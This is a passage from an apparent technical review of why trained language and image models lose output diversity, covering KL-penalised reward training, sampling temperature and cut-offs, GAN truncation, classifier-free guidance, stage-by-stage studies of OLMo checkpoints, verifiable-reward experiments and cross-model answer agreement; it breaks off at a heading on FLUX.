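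Li and colleagues changed both the direction of the penalty and how they applied it. Before training, they had the starting model attempt each problem eight times. They applied the new penalty only to problems the model solved at least six times, using its correct answers from those attempts. They trained on the harder problems without a penalty. With forward KL, the penalty amounts to supervised fine-tuning on those correct answers. They describe this as rehearsal, and it may work mainly because it stops the model from forgetting what it could already do.

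Using all the problems for both purposes raised the score with 16 attempts on Bird to 76.6, above the starting model's. But the score for a single answer fell to 57.4, below that of plain GRPO. The change therefore shifted the trade-off between the best answer and the range of answers without removing it.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, accept the target that GX-Chen and colleagues criticise. This target is the starting model's distribution with the wrong answers removed and the relative probabilities of the correct ones unchanged. It is also the optimum under equal rewards as β approaches zero. In their view, models lose variety because ordinary reward training approaches this target through reverse KL and concentrates on part of it. They used a family of divergences that ranges from mode-seeking to mass-covering, and tested it on proofs in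 Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. At the mass-covering end, their method proved a wider range of theorems than any earlier method they compared. This suggests that real models don't always reach the optimum, in which case the direction of the divergence matters.

*MaD-RL* (2026) avoids the dispute over the reference model by rewarding the whole distribution of answers instead of each answer separately. The developer specifies the desired distribution, and training compares it with the frequencies of the model's answers, using forward KL, reverse KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence. The method suits tasks such as a coin toss, where the right frequencies are known, but nobody knows the right frequencies for jokes about coffee.

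## The view that sampling settings cause it

On this view, a trained generator can still produce a wide range of outputs, but its sampling settings restrict it to the most typical ones. Anyone who runs the generator can change those settings without retraining it, so this view is easier to test than the other three.

### Temperature and cut-offs in text

Before the program draws a token, a temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a temperature of 1/3 cubes them before rescaling, which raises the leading answer in the three-answer example from 50 to 78 percent. As the temperature approaches zero, the program picks the most probable token every time.

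The rule acts on one token at a time, so it favours common choices at each step rather than the most common complete text. Suppose a model opens 60 percent of its stories with "Once" and continues them in ten equally likely ways, and opens the other 40 percent with "Call" and always continues them the same way. The "Call" story is the most common single story, at 40 percent, because each "Once" story accounts for only 6 percent. A temperature of one third raises the total share of "Once" stories to 77 percent and reduces the share of the "Call" story to 23 percent.

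Cut-offs remove unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share p, so it keeps more tokens when many are plausible. With p at 0.75, nucleus sampling keeps only A and B in the three-answer example, and their probabilities rise to 62.5 and 37.5 percent. The effective number of answers falls from 2.6 to 1.9.

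These settings make output narrower than the model's distribution, but not necessarily narrower than human writing. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling and compared it with other rules on GPT-2, an early language model. Searching for the most probable continuation produced repetitive text, including a passage that kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. Sampling from the unaltered probabilities produced incoherent text, because tens of thousands of unlikely tokens together held too large a share of the probability. Measured by GPT-2's probabilities, human text was less predictable than the repetitive text and more predictable than the incoherent text, and text from nucleus sampling came closest to the human level.

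Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding every token below some probability can guarantee that the remaining tokens all have a true probability above zero. A moderate cut-off can therefore correct errors of imitation. Newer models may still need one, since Banayeeanzade and colleagues found errors in how these models rank tokens.

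### Truncation in adversarial networks

A GAN turns a list of random numbers into a picture. In training, these numbers often come from a bell curve centred on zero. In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) left the trained generator unchanged but redrew every number that fell outside a chosen range around zero. As they narrowed the range, individual pictures improved, variety fell and the pictures approached the mode of the generator's output. This method, which they call the "truncation trick", did not work on every generator, and some of the larger ones produced oversaturated pictures.

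Another version first converts the random numbers into an internal code, then moves the code towards the average of all codes. *TopP&R* (2023) gives the formula:

new code = average code + ψ × (code − average code)

A ψ of 1 changes nothing, 0.5 halves every code's distance from the average, and 0 gives the same picture every time. The formula uses an average of codes rather than pixels, so the picture generated from that average need not be blurry.

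Truncation can make individual pictures more convincing to people while moving the whole set further from the data. *HYPE* (2019) tested this with StyleGAN, a generator of faces. People took 28.4 percent of its truncated faces for real photographs, compared with 18.5 percent of the untruncated ones. But truncation also raised the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated pictures is from a set of real ones, from 4.4 to 13.8. The two measures can disagree because a person who judges one face at a time can't see which faces are missing from the set.

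### Classifier-free guidance

Simply reducing the random noise in a diffusion model makes its pictures blurry, so developers use guidance instead. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, describe the standard method. They train one network to predict the noise in a picture both with and without the prompt, by leaving the prompt out of a random share of the training examples. At each denoising step, the sampler then combines the two predictions:

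guided prediction = (1 + w) × prediction with prompt − w × prediction without prompt

When w is 0, guidance is off. A larger w exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. Many researchers state the guidance scale as 1 + w, so a scale of 5 means a w of 4.

The usual interpretation of this formula is that guidance changes the probability of each finished picture as follows:

guided probability ∝ probability under the prompt × (identification score)^w

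The identification score is the probability that an ideal classifier, shown only the picture, would give to the prompt. Suppose two pictures are equally likely under the prompt "a dog", but one has a score of 0.95 and the other 0.6. When w is 4, the first becomes (0.95 / 0.6)⁴, or about 6.3, times as likely as the second.

Guidance therefore favours the most recognisable picture, which need not be the most frequent one and is closer to a prototype than to the mode. Even if the picture with a score of 0.6 had been three times as likely as the other under the prompt, guidance would still make the other about 2.1 times as likely. A dog half hidden behind a sofa may be common in family photographs, but it scores lower than a dog in profile on a plain background because it also suits prompts about furniture, while the profile suits few other prompts.

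Other work on guidance supports this reading. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) derives formulas showing that, in a related kind of generator, guidance shifts probability from outputs that several classes share to outputs that only one class produces. Zhao and Schwing (2025) found in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* that guidance pushes samples away from the boundaries between classes, where a picture could belong to either.

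Ho and Salimans measured the effect on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, using class labels instead of text prompts. The table shows their results for 128 by 128 pixel pictures. The Inception Score is higher when a classifier recognises the pictures with more confidence.

| w | FID (lower is closer to real photographs) | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
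| 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

The pictures moved closer to real photographs with a little guidance, then further away as guidance increased. Brock and colleagues give an Inception Score of 233 for real ImageNet photographs, so with w at 1 or above, the generated pictures were easier for the classifier to recognise than real ones.

#### The same target as reward training

The formula for guided probability has the same form as the optimum under a KL penalty. If the reward is the logarithm of the identification score and β is 1/w, the two are identical, so a w of 4 corresponds to a β of 0.25. *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (Metzer, Elad and colleagues, 2026) makes the same connection. It proves that no distribution with the same KL divergence from the unguided one matches the prompt better than the guided distribution, and that each further improvement of the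 same size requires a larger increase in divergence. In theory, guidance can therefore narrow output as reward training does, without changing the model.

With guidance off (a scale of 1), their pictures from FLUX.2 Klein 4B, a recent image model, varied widely in layout, light, pose and style for the same prompt. At 6.25, a recommended scale for this model, corgis in space all had the same pose on a bicycle in front of a galaxy. Pictures of houses still showed different buildings at a scale of 13, so the effect depends on the prompt. Because the model was the same throughout, this is good evidence that guidance itself can cause narrowing. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports that an older model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, also lost variety when its guidance scale was raised from 3.5 to 7.5.

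#### Why the power formula is only approximate

Guidance applies the power to distributions that already contain noise, so real samplers do not produce the distribution in the formula. To produce it, a sampler would have to apply the power to the distribution of clean pictures and then work out the effect of adding noise.

Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, show the difference with an example in which each output is a single number, with a variance of 1 under the prompt and 2 without it. With w at 4, the formula predicts a variance of 0.33. A sampler that adds fresh noise at every step gives 0.22, and one that adds none gives 0.06. Guidance can therefore narrow output much more than the formula predicts, although Bradley and Nakkiran note that the two samplers seem to behave similarly in practice.

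Guidance can also move output away from the centre of what a prompt covers. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, proved for simple mixtures that stronger guidance draws more samples from the edge of the prompt's range. If the network's predictions contain any error, sufficiently strong guidance pushes samples outside the range altogether, which could explain why strong guidance produces distorted pictures. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) adds that with many classes, samples gather at the edge only for the outermost classes. Strongly guided output for those classes is narrow and easy to recognise but not typical.

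### Three stages of guidance

The power formula leaves equally recognisable pictures in their original proportions, so it does not explain why guidance would drop a rarer kind of picture that fits the prompt just as well. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) explains this by following the sampler from noise to picture, assuming that a prompt covers several separate kinds of picture, or modes, some more common than others.

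In the first stage, the noise hides the differences between the modes, so the prediction reflects only their weighted average. Guidance strengthens the pull in that direction by moving the target further out. Suppose a prompt has a common mode at +1 with 80 percent of the probability and a rare one at −1 with 20 percent, while the average without a prompt is 0. The weighted average is 0.6, and a guidance scale of 5 moves the target to 3, well past the common mode.

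In the second stage, the modes separate and each run heads for one of them. Jin and colleagues proved that, with two modes, runs in a certain region still reach the rarer one, however strong the guidance. But the first stage leaves few runs in that region, so the rarer mode seldom appears. In the third stage, guidance pulls runs within the same mode closer together, so the pictures vary less in their fine details.

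The first two stages make output more typical because the pull favours whichever mode is more common. Lee, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion*, found the same pattern in a two-dimensional example with eight modes on an inner ring, which held 80 percent of the data, and eight on an outer ring. Guided samples covered only the inner ring. The researchers recovered the outer modes by choosing more varied starting noise, without retraining the generator, so it could still produce them.

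Jin and colleagues tested their account on real image models. For the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean", strong guidance in the early steps produced mostly rooms with large windows and cool colours, whether or not it stayed strong later. Weak early guidance produced more varied layouts and colours. To test the third stage, they started runs from the same noise and added small random changes partway through. The finished pictures differed about a quarter as much with strong late guidance as with weak guidance throughout.

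They then tried a guidance schedule that is weak at first, strong in the middle and weak at the end. At an average scale of 9 and with only ten denoising steps, their diversity score rose from 1.08 to 1.22, and the pictures also scored higher on a model of human preferences. With twenty steps, the diversity score rose only from 1.20 to 1.23. Under constant guidance, the diversity score hardly changed between scales of 3 and 9, although the theory predicts a fall. Strong guidance also made the pictures heavily oversaturated, and such faults may have added differences that raised the diversity score.

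### Selection by preference without training

Developers choose these settings because people prefer the results. Holtzman and colleagues used human ratings to support nucleus sampling. Guidance became standard for image generators because pictures made without it often look incoherent and fail to match the prompt. A developer who tries several values and keeps the one people like best is selecting for human preferences, much as preference tuning does, but without changing the model. This selection is much cruder than preference tuning because people decide only how strong the effect is, while the method determines whether it favours probable tokens, average codes or recognisable pictures.

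Bradley and Nakkiran distinguish two reasons why people may prefer guided pictures. Guidance may improve on the data, for example by showing an isolated subject where many web pictures are cluttered. It may also keep the sampler away from pictures that the network has learned badly. Only the first reason involves a taste for conventional pictures. Bradley and Nakkiran think both are likely, and the ImageNet results fit this, since a little guidance reduced the distance from real photographs and more guidance increased it.

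A setting can also be trained into the model. In *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance*, Tang, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained a network to make the guided prediction directly. They measured its variety by recall, roughly the share of real pictures that fall within the generator's range. The image model DiT-XL/2 had a recall of 0.67 without guidance, 0.57 with it and 0.66 with their training. Their version also had a better FID than ordinary guidance (2.03 compared with 2.27), so the pictures could improve without most of the loss of variety that guidance had caused. But users of such a network can no longer turn guidance off unless the network takes the guidance strength as an input.

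### Narrowness that remains when settings are relaxed

If sampling settings were the whole cause, relaxing them would restore the variety. This happened with FLUX.2, but *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) reports a weaker effect in another image model. Applying guidance during only part of the denoising process raised the Vendi score, an effective number of different pictures, from 2.35 to 2.49, a small change compared with the score's standard deviation of about 0.8. Another method, CADS, raised the score to 7.05 but cut the measured match to the prompt by almost half. The first result suggests that some of the narrowness has another source, though a full test would turn guidance off completely.

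Raising the temperature weakens a language model's strong preferences only slowly. A model that answers "heads" 94 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 will still do so about 80 percent of the time at 2. Other text may be incoherent by then, since Nik Khah and Bahreini saw coherence fall at only 1.3. Some tuned language models still produce a narrow range of outputs at high temperatures, which sampling settings cannot explain.

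Temperature also cannot explain which answer a model favours, because it never changes how tokens rank by probability, and a cut-off removes only the least likely ones. A low temperature could have made the name Elias more frequent in generated stories, but only if training had already made it one of the likeliest choices.

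## Which training stages and rewards narrow language models

The four views predict a loss of variety at different points. If imitation is the cause, the base model should already be narrow, or should become narrow when supervised fine-tuning trains it on a smaller range of examples. If human raters are the cause, most of the loss should come during preference tuning, and it should be largest where many answers are equally good. If maximising any reward is enough to narrow output, verifiable rewards should narrow it too. If sampling settings are the cause, models from different stages should be about equally varied at the same settings.

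Earlier studies established that tuned models are less varied, but provided less evidence about when the loss occurs. In 2024, Robert Kirk and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback left output less varied than supervised fine-tuning alone did. Peter West and Christopher Potts found in 2025 that base models beat tuned ones at random choices and creative writing. Zhang and colleagues also measured a large fall in diversity between the base and preference-tuned versions of Tülu 3 70B. Comparing a base model with a finished one spans several training stages, so it can't show which one narrowed the output. A few developers now publish a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after every stage, so later researchers could examine each one. They often found that the largest loss comes early, in supervised fine-tuning.

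### Three lineages of OLMo 3

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 checkpoints of OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters, all descended from one base model. They fall into three lineages:

- The Think models learned from about 2.3 million worked examples of reasoning, which only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, had written. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards followed.
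- The Instruct models went through the same three stages, but with about 2.2 million examples from more sources, including several GPT models, and without the written-out reasoning.
- The six RL-Zero models skipped the first two stages. Their developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a mixture.

The preference tuning here was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

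Karouzos and colleagues gave the models 15 tasks, including summaries, programming, mathematics, stories and contested questions of value. They drew 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and removed any written-out reasoning before comparing them. They counted distinct words and phrases, measured the distance between embeddings, checked whether answers implied or contradicted each other, and calculated the Vendi score, an effective number of different answers. The table shows changes in embedding distance as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over the tasks.

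| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93 |

Sampling settings can't explain these differences, since every model used the same ones. The shared settings lowered the base model's embedding distance only modestly, by 11 percent compared with its recommended settings.

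Both full lineages ended up almost equally narrow, with the effective number of answers falling from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8. Wording did not narrow in the same way. In the Think model's stories, the score for distinct words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the model told more similar stories in more varied language.

#### What the training data explain

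The same three methods caused losses at different stages, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to the data. Two teachers from related model families would supply a narrower set of answers to imitate than a wider mixture would. The comparison is complicated because the Instruct lineage started its fine-tuning from the fine-tuned Think model instead of the base model. Its 38 percent loss is therefore what remained after training on the broader data recovered a median of 40 percent of the variety that Think had lost.

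That recovery is good evidence for the imitation view. Supervised fine-tuning removed variety with one dataset and restored some with another, which would be unexpected if the method itself were at fault. But the datasets differ in more than their number of sources, and no experiment in this study varied only the number of teachers. Springer and colleagues ran a controlled test of this kind with story topics, and there too the range of the data determined the range of the output.

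#### Whether ties lose the most

The evidence fits the rater view less well. The Instruct models lost 23 points in preference tuning. Typicality bias should do most harm in creative writing, but at this stage the effective number of stories fell only from 3.2 to 2.8, while the number of summaries of BBC news articles halved from 3.2 to 1.6. A news article also has many acceptable summaries, so the pattern doesn't refute the theory. But GPT models judged some of the preference pairs for the Instruct lineage, so a loss at this stage need not reflect human taste.

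Variety also fell sharply on problems with one right answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fine-tuning left Think with 36 percent of the base model's variety. Some of that loss is desirable, because wrong answers add variety and a better model gives fewer of them. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct answers only. The share of the loss that remained was 83 percent for instructions with checkable constraints, 57 to 64 percent for mathematics, and 38 percent and less than 10 percent for two sets of programming problems.

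The remaining narrowness makes repeated sampling less useful, because near-identical attempts add little information. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56 to 80 percent, but raised Think's by only 0.4 points, to 93.4 percent.

These are all measurements of variety. Karouzos and colleagues did not test whether the surviving answers were most common in the training data.

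### Other stage-by-stage measurements

Studies of other checkpoints disagree about how much of the lost variety comes from preference tuning. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) measures variety by having a separate base model read ten responses to the same prompt in sequence. If the responses are alike, the later ones become easy to predict. The score multiplies how unpredictable the later responses remain by a measure of coherence, so random text does not count as varied.

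The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 0.481 on general requests as a base model, 0.329 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.286 after preference tuning and 0.281 after training with verifiable rewards. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for about three quarters of the fall. The remaining surprise can also fall because each response is predictable by itself, so the score does not cleanly separate narrow output from typical output.

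Model size may also affect which training stage narrows output most. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, in stories by two OLMo 2 models. In the 7-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning lowered it by 42.3 percent and preference tuning by 20.5 percent. In the 13-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning lowered it by only 14.9 percent and preference tuning by 25.6 percent.

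#### Continuing human fiction

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked whether tuned models also move towards a common kind of writing. They took 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 written to set prompts in workshops, and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. They cut each story at four points, and four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model wrote five continuations from each point. In the table, which covers the *New Yorker* stories, the first row shows how much style varied from story to story, relative to the human originals. The second shows how far the styles were from the human ones. The last shows how unevenly the text moved from topic to topic; human writers tend to stay with a subject and then jump.

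| Measure | Human | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in style | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Distance from human style | – | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Unevenness of topic | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |

The base model was far more varied in style than the human authors, so part of the fall at fine-tuning corrected an excess. The prompt format also changed at that step, from the bare opening for the base model to a chat request for the tuned models. But variation among the five continuations of the same opening fell only to 0.83 times the base model's level after supervised fine-tuning, then to about 0.4 times after the later stages. By this measure, preference tuning removed more than twice as much variety as fine-tuning did.

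The final model tended to continue literary openings in an ordinary style. The human *New Yorker* stories differed sharply in style from the workshop and StoryStar stories, which resembled each other. In the model's continuations, the largest style difference between sources fell from 0.61 to 0.01, and all three groups were closer to the human workshop and StoryStar fiction than to *The New Yorker*.

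The final tuned model's *New Yorker* continuations were calmer than the text in any of the human collections. Sentences showing conflict, surprise or curiosity made up about 20 percent of the continuations, compared with about 41 percent of the human *New Yorker* text and 23 to 26 percent of the other human stories. Imitation of common fiction would not explain this result, and Li and colleagues leave open whether the preference data, the fine-tuning examples or the rewards caused it.

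### Narrowing under verifiable rewards

An automatic check gives two correct answers the same reward however familiar they are, so it tests the reward view without raters. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* proves that, under such a reward, a model that always gives one correct answer and a model that uses all of them both receive the maximum. Any narrowing among correct answers must then come from how training reaches that maximum, for example by strengthening an answer that was already the most likely.

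The RL-Zero models kept 93 percent of the base model's variety, but this is weak evidence about what stronger reward training would do, because most of them had learned little. They solved between 50 and 61 percent of the GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56 percent for the base model. In the Instruct lineage, reinforcement learning raised GSM8K accuracy from 77 to 80 percent and removed 37 percent of the base model's variety on those problems.

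#### Counting every solution

The clearest evidence comes from Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines three or four given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Zhou and Li (2026) used it in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* because a program can list every solution, which let them count the ones a model never finds. Most studies of variety compare only the answers that models give.

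Both training runs used Qwen models with 3 billion parameters. One used PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method, and the other used GRPO. "Solutions found" is the average share of all solutions to a problem that appeared in 320 attempts.

| Checkpoint | Correct in one attempt | Correct within 256 attempts | Solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
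| PPO, step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

In both runs, later checkpoints were much more likely to be right on a single attempt but less likely to be right at least once in many attempts. Coverage of solutions fell by 67 percent in the PPO run and 43 percent in the GRPO run. The PPO drop is measured from step 50, after training had taught the model to answer. The base model found even fewer solutions because less than 3 percent of its output was in a valid format.

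The PPO model's coverage fell from 56.4 to 28.6 percent even on the 58 problems it solved at both step 50 and step 275, so forgetting how to solve the harder problems cannot explain the whole decline. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 lifted the late model's coverage only from 11.1 to 12.7 percent, so sampling is not the main cause either.

The model mostly lost variety in how it began solutions, but it could still complete solutions that it no longer started on its own. Zhou and Li grouped solutions by their first number and operation, such as "4 ×", and found 28 openings that the model had used at step 50 but never used in 320 attempts at step 275. When they supplied one of these openings, the later model completed a valid solution 53 percent of the time, slightly more often than the earlier model. Verbalized sampling also recovers answers that tuning had hidden, but asking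 this model for a different method raised coverage by only 1.4 points.

Supervised fine-tuning on several solutions per problem produced much more variety than GRPO. Zhou and Li's fine-tuned model covered 70.9 percent of solutions, compared with 26.8 percent for the late GRPO model, but it was right less often on single attempts, at 33.3 percent compared with 42.9 percent. Coverage with fine-tuning rose from 47.1 percent with one example solution per problem to 76.6 percent with eight. These results match both the imitation view, which predicts that a good range of examples protects variety, and the reward view, which predicts that reward training reduces it.

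#### Mathematics and larger models

The gain from reward training can almost disappear when a model has many attempts at each problem. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, reinforcement learning raised the average success rate on six sets of mathematics problems from 37.9 to 51.0 percent with one attempt. With 64 attempts, it raised the rate only from 75.4 to 76.0 percent. The share of distinct solution paths fell from 78 to 44 percent after training.

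One problem is to find how many cookies a baker made last year, given this year's total. The base model worked backwards from the total in 10 of its 59 correct answers. After reward training, none of the model's 64 answers worked backwards, and 53 set up the same kind of equation. The less common method disappeared on this problem, but Zhou and Li did not test whether the surviving methods were generally the typical ones.

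*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) tracks the loss of variety during reinforcement learning. At first, reinforcement learning solved new training questions faster than repeated sampling from the starting model, but it slowed and eventually solved fewer questions with the same number of samples. The loss of variety also spread to questions the model had not yet solved, where it could not have resulted from the model having already found the answer.

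Success over many attempts can also fall during supervised fine-tuning. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports such a fall in a small Gemma model trained on mathematics. Training with verifiable rewards does not always cause one. Zhou and Li found that, between supervised fine-tuning and the final stage, OLMo 3 checkpoints improved from 44.7 to 61.3 percent on one attempt and from 78.1 to 82.8 percent on 64, with little change in how varied their first calculations were. OLMo 3 had gone through supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning before the rewards, whereas the Qwen model went straight from base model to rewards. How much a reward narrows a model may depend on the starting point, though no experiment here changed the starting point alone.

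### Chat templates and other formats

A chat model receives a request inside a template, with special markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. In *The Price of Format* (2025), Yun and colleagues argue that the template itself narrows output, even at high sampling temperatures. On this account, the model can still produce varied answers, but the markers steer it toward a particular kind of reply.

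In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) asked three base models, which have had no chat training, to complete metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. With a plain opening, Llama 3.1 8B compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When "Sure! Happy to help." came before the same opening, it compared time to a river in 87 percent of its answers. With that greeting, OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared time to a thief in 85 and 76 percent of their answers, respectively. Giving the models three well-known metaphors as examples, without the greeting, also narrowed their output.

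A base model can therefore be varied overall but narrow in a particular context. This changes what the imitation view predicts, because a faithful imitator should give conventional replies if the polite assistants in its data did. Chat training may then only keep the model in that context. Some recent base models have probably also seen many chat transcripts, which would strengthen the effect.

Templates can't be the whole explanation, since variety often changes again between later stages that use the same template. Karouzos and colleagues tested a different part of the format by making the Think models answer without written-out reasoning. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and 32 on geometry. They conclude that variety did not recover on any task, but their Vendi scores for summaries rose. For Reddit posts, the final model went from 2.2 effective summaries to 3.0, compared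 with 4.2 for the base model. An automatic judge rated the new summaries much lower, so some of the added variety may have come from worse summaries.

#### Whether fine-tuning can introduce a favourite

If formats only reveal existing preferences, it should be hard to create new ones by fine-tuning. Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama base model on about a thousand general examples, including 30 metaphors about unrelated topics. This made it favour one comparison for most of the five test topics. Adding a single example of an already favoured comparison raised its share to 48 to 92 percent, depending on the topic, but a single example of an odd comparison, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect.

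They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a favourite but not introduce one. Their own results limit this conclusion, because the model did learn the odd comparison for time after five to seven copies. Real fine-tuning sets contain millions of examples and could easily repeat a pattern that often. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) supports the milder claim that fine-tuning often settles on a pattern already present. In tasks that ask for random choices, it finds that a base model's answers vary with the wording of the prompt. After fine-tuning, the model gives nearly the same distribution for every wording, and it closely matches one of the base model's distributions. Preference tuning then concentrates the answers on some of that distribution's peaks.

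### Agreement between different companies' models

A model can repeat itself without agreeing with other models, so agreement between models needs a separate explanation. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty developers for one-word answers in 96 categories, eight times each. Matching single words exactly avoids the dispute over embedding thresholds that Schaeffer and colleagues raised about earlier evidence.

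When the models were asked for a tree, 95 percent of their answers were "oak". "Hammer" made up 95 percent of the tools and "rose" 92 percent of the flowers. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer took at least 80 percent of the total. When a model did not give the most common answer, it usually gave the second most common one. For example, "mustard" made up 91 percent of the condiments other than ketchup. When Parikh removed the one-word limit, "oak" still came first in 95 percent of the replies, so the limit did not cause the agreement.

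For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models with a survey of people's first answers, and the models were more concentrated in 18. Only 31 percent of people answered "oak" first. With one answer per model, as there was per person, models averaged 2.2 effective answers across 14 categories with full data, while people averaged 8.9. The survey covered US undergraduates in about 2004, and a broader group would probably have varied more.

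This is one of the few studies to measure typicality as well as variety, and its result is mixed. Like people, the models agree on familiar examples, but often not the same ones people choose. In those 14 categories, 92 percent of the models' votes went to an answer that at least one person had given, but models and people shared a favourite in only five. Word frequency explains the models' choices even less well. Their favourite was the most common word among their answers in only 14 of the 96 categories. If models chose among those answers in proportion to how often each word occurs in text, the favourite would average 12 percent of the votes instead of 63 percent.

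#### What shared data could explain

Developers train on much of the same web text, which could give their base models similar preferences before any tuning. Parikh tested four base models by listing the most popular answers in each category, about six on average, and checking which one each model considered most probable. That answer matched the favourite of the 105 models in 56 to 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent expected by chance. Supervised fine-tuning then raised the share of OLMo 3.1 32B's answers that gave the favourite from 23 to 54 percent, and later stages changed it little. Part of the increase comes from learning to answer the question at all, since base models often continue the text instead.

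Developers also train on the output of other companies' models, and OLMo 3's fine-tuning data include such output. This could pass habits from one model to another. A possible example is the word "serendipity", which made up 46 percent of all answers to "Pick a word" although it is rare in ordinary text. The OLMo 3.1 base model never gave it in 199 attempts, but after supervised fine-tuning it was the top answer, at 14 percent. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. In some of them, a simulated software tool returns random words, most often "serendipity". Rewards made the shared answer less common in this case, as its share fell to 7 percent after preference tuning and 2 percent after reinforcement learning. The link to the training data is only a correlation, and two smaller models with similar training never gave the word.

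How much tuned models agree also depends on the task. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compares 15 base models with their tuned versions when asked to choose a number. Every tuned model spread its choices less evenly than its base version. Tuning also made the models avoid round numbers, which the base models had not done. But the tuned models favoured different numbers from one another, and these could not be predicted from the base versions. Apart from 7 as a choice between 1 and 10, they did not match the numbers people favour.

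## What preference tuning does to image generators

Image generators produce no words, so stock phrases and chat templates cannot explain any narrowing in their output. If tuning on human preferences also makes their images less varied, the narrowing is not peculiar to language. Several experiments found that tuning reduced variety, sometimes severely. But the remaining images were not clearly the most typical ones, and some tuning methods avoided the loss.

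### How developers tune a generator on human choices

Preference tuning starts with people choosing between pictures made for the same prompt. Pick-a-Pic and the Human Preference Dataset v2 (HPD v2) are two large collections of such choices. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) reports that anonymous internet users made the choices in Pick-a-Pic and contract workers made those in HPD v2. It also found that prompts occurring more than 50 times make up 4.7 percent of the distinct prompts in Pick-a-Pic but 34.9 percent of the data.

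Developers then train a reward model on the choices. Two common reward models are PickScore, trained on Pick-a-Pic, and HPS-v2.1, trained on HPD v2. Both are fine-tuned from CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. HPS-v2.1 scores a picture by the cosine similarity between its embedding and the prompt's. Training on human choices adjusts the embeddings so that the preferred picture in a pair tends to score higher.

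The last stage tunes the generator to raise this score. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapts GRPO to flow-matching models, which are closely related to diffusion models. These models normally follow a fixed path from the starting noise to the picture, which leaves nothing to explore along the way. Flow-GRPO therefore adds random noise at each step and adjusts the step so that the overall distribution of pictures stays the same. The reward model scores only the finished pictures in each group. Training then makes every step that led to an above-average picture more likely and every step that led to a below-average one less likely.

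GRPO compares each picture with the others in its group by subtracting the group's mean score from the picture's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32 therefore have the same effect on training as scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. If the pictures in a group are equally good but the reward model scores brighter ones slightly higher, that small difference determines the whole update.

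### Loss of variety in FLUX

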